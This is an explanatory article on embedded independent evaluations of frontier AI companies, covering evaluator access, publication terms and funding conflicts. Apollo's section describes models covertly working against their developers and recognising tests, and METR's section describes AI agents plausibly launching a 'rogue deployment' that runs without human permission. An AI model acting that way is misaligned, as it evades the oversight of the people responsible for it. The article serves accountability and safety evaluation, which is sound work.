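Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

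Conversations with employees are especially useful for checking a judgment call. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped trying to improve a model's score because the release date had arrived. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that the team had stopped for the wrong reason.

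Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody forced it to, but also recognize that it has not kept Altman's promise. Both points seem right. Transluce will report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, giving readers some basis for judging whether the restrictions mattered. It will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on evidence the public can't see.

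#### Testing a developer's claims

Apollo Research proposes to organize the work around specific claims that a developer makes and an evaluator tries to verify or disprove, a design it sets out in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is concerned with models that covertly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence:

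1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about it, the company would detect that reasoning.

A developer's definite claims are much easier to prove wrong than a general assurance that risk is low. One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. Supporting that claim is harder, because a search that finds no attempts is weak evidence unless the fourth claim is also true. If the model recognizes tests, that could similarly weaken the second claim.

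The same design would work for a dangerous capability. A developer could claim that an insider with $5,000 and six months could not use the model to attack a power station, and an outside team could spend a month trying to disprove the claim. But evaluators who test only the listed claims may miss other routes to harm. OpenAI gives METR some room to look for these in one assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

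#### Publication and money

Companies and evaluators argued over publication before they settled these terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Some of the secrets are hard to separate from the evidence. The amount of computation used to train a model, for example, may be both commercially valuable and relevant to how dangerous the model is.

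Evaluators also need money, and taking it from the developer is awkward. Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A critical report might put that other business at risk, even if the evaluation contract guaranteed payment.

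Nonprofit evaluators protect their independence in different ways. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. Apollo Research generally asks for a market-rate fee, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in the developer from the evaluation. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it needs developers' money less. Even a well-funded evaluator, however, still needs the developer to give it access.

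### An evaluator's own judgment calls

METR has been unusually frank about how that dependence affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. The four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and much private information, and none had a right to approve the public report. Even so, METR warned that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

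Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. If a future report used the same rule, readers could not tell whether a missing company had never joined or had left because it disliked what METR found. The companies could also remove or anonymize private information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it called a subjective judgment, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

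METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected smaller decisions too. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and did not think especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is defensible, but they all favor the companies, and a reader can't estimate how much they changed the overall impression. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

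Such relationships also give outsiders evidence they would otherwise never get. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticized its staff survey. For that review, METR could read five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents could get the same evidence without having to stay on good terms with the company.

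Evaluators also need enough people to examine what they receive. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes METR's access. But he argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how evaluators may respond to such a shortage. Three researchers had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgment and reliability. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents'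 output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents also need evaluation.

Readers of an outside assessment should therefore ask for the same records they would want from the person who signs off on a company's own assessment, starting with a list of the transcripts a person read. The three researchers disclosed how much they had delegated, so readers can discount their findings accordingly. No general standard yet requires other evaluators to disclose this.
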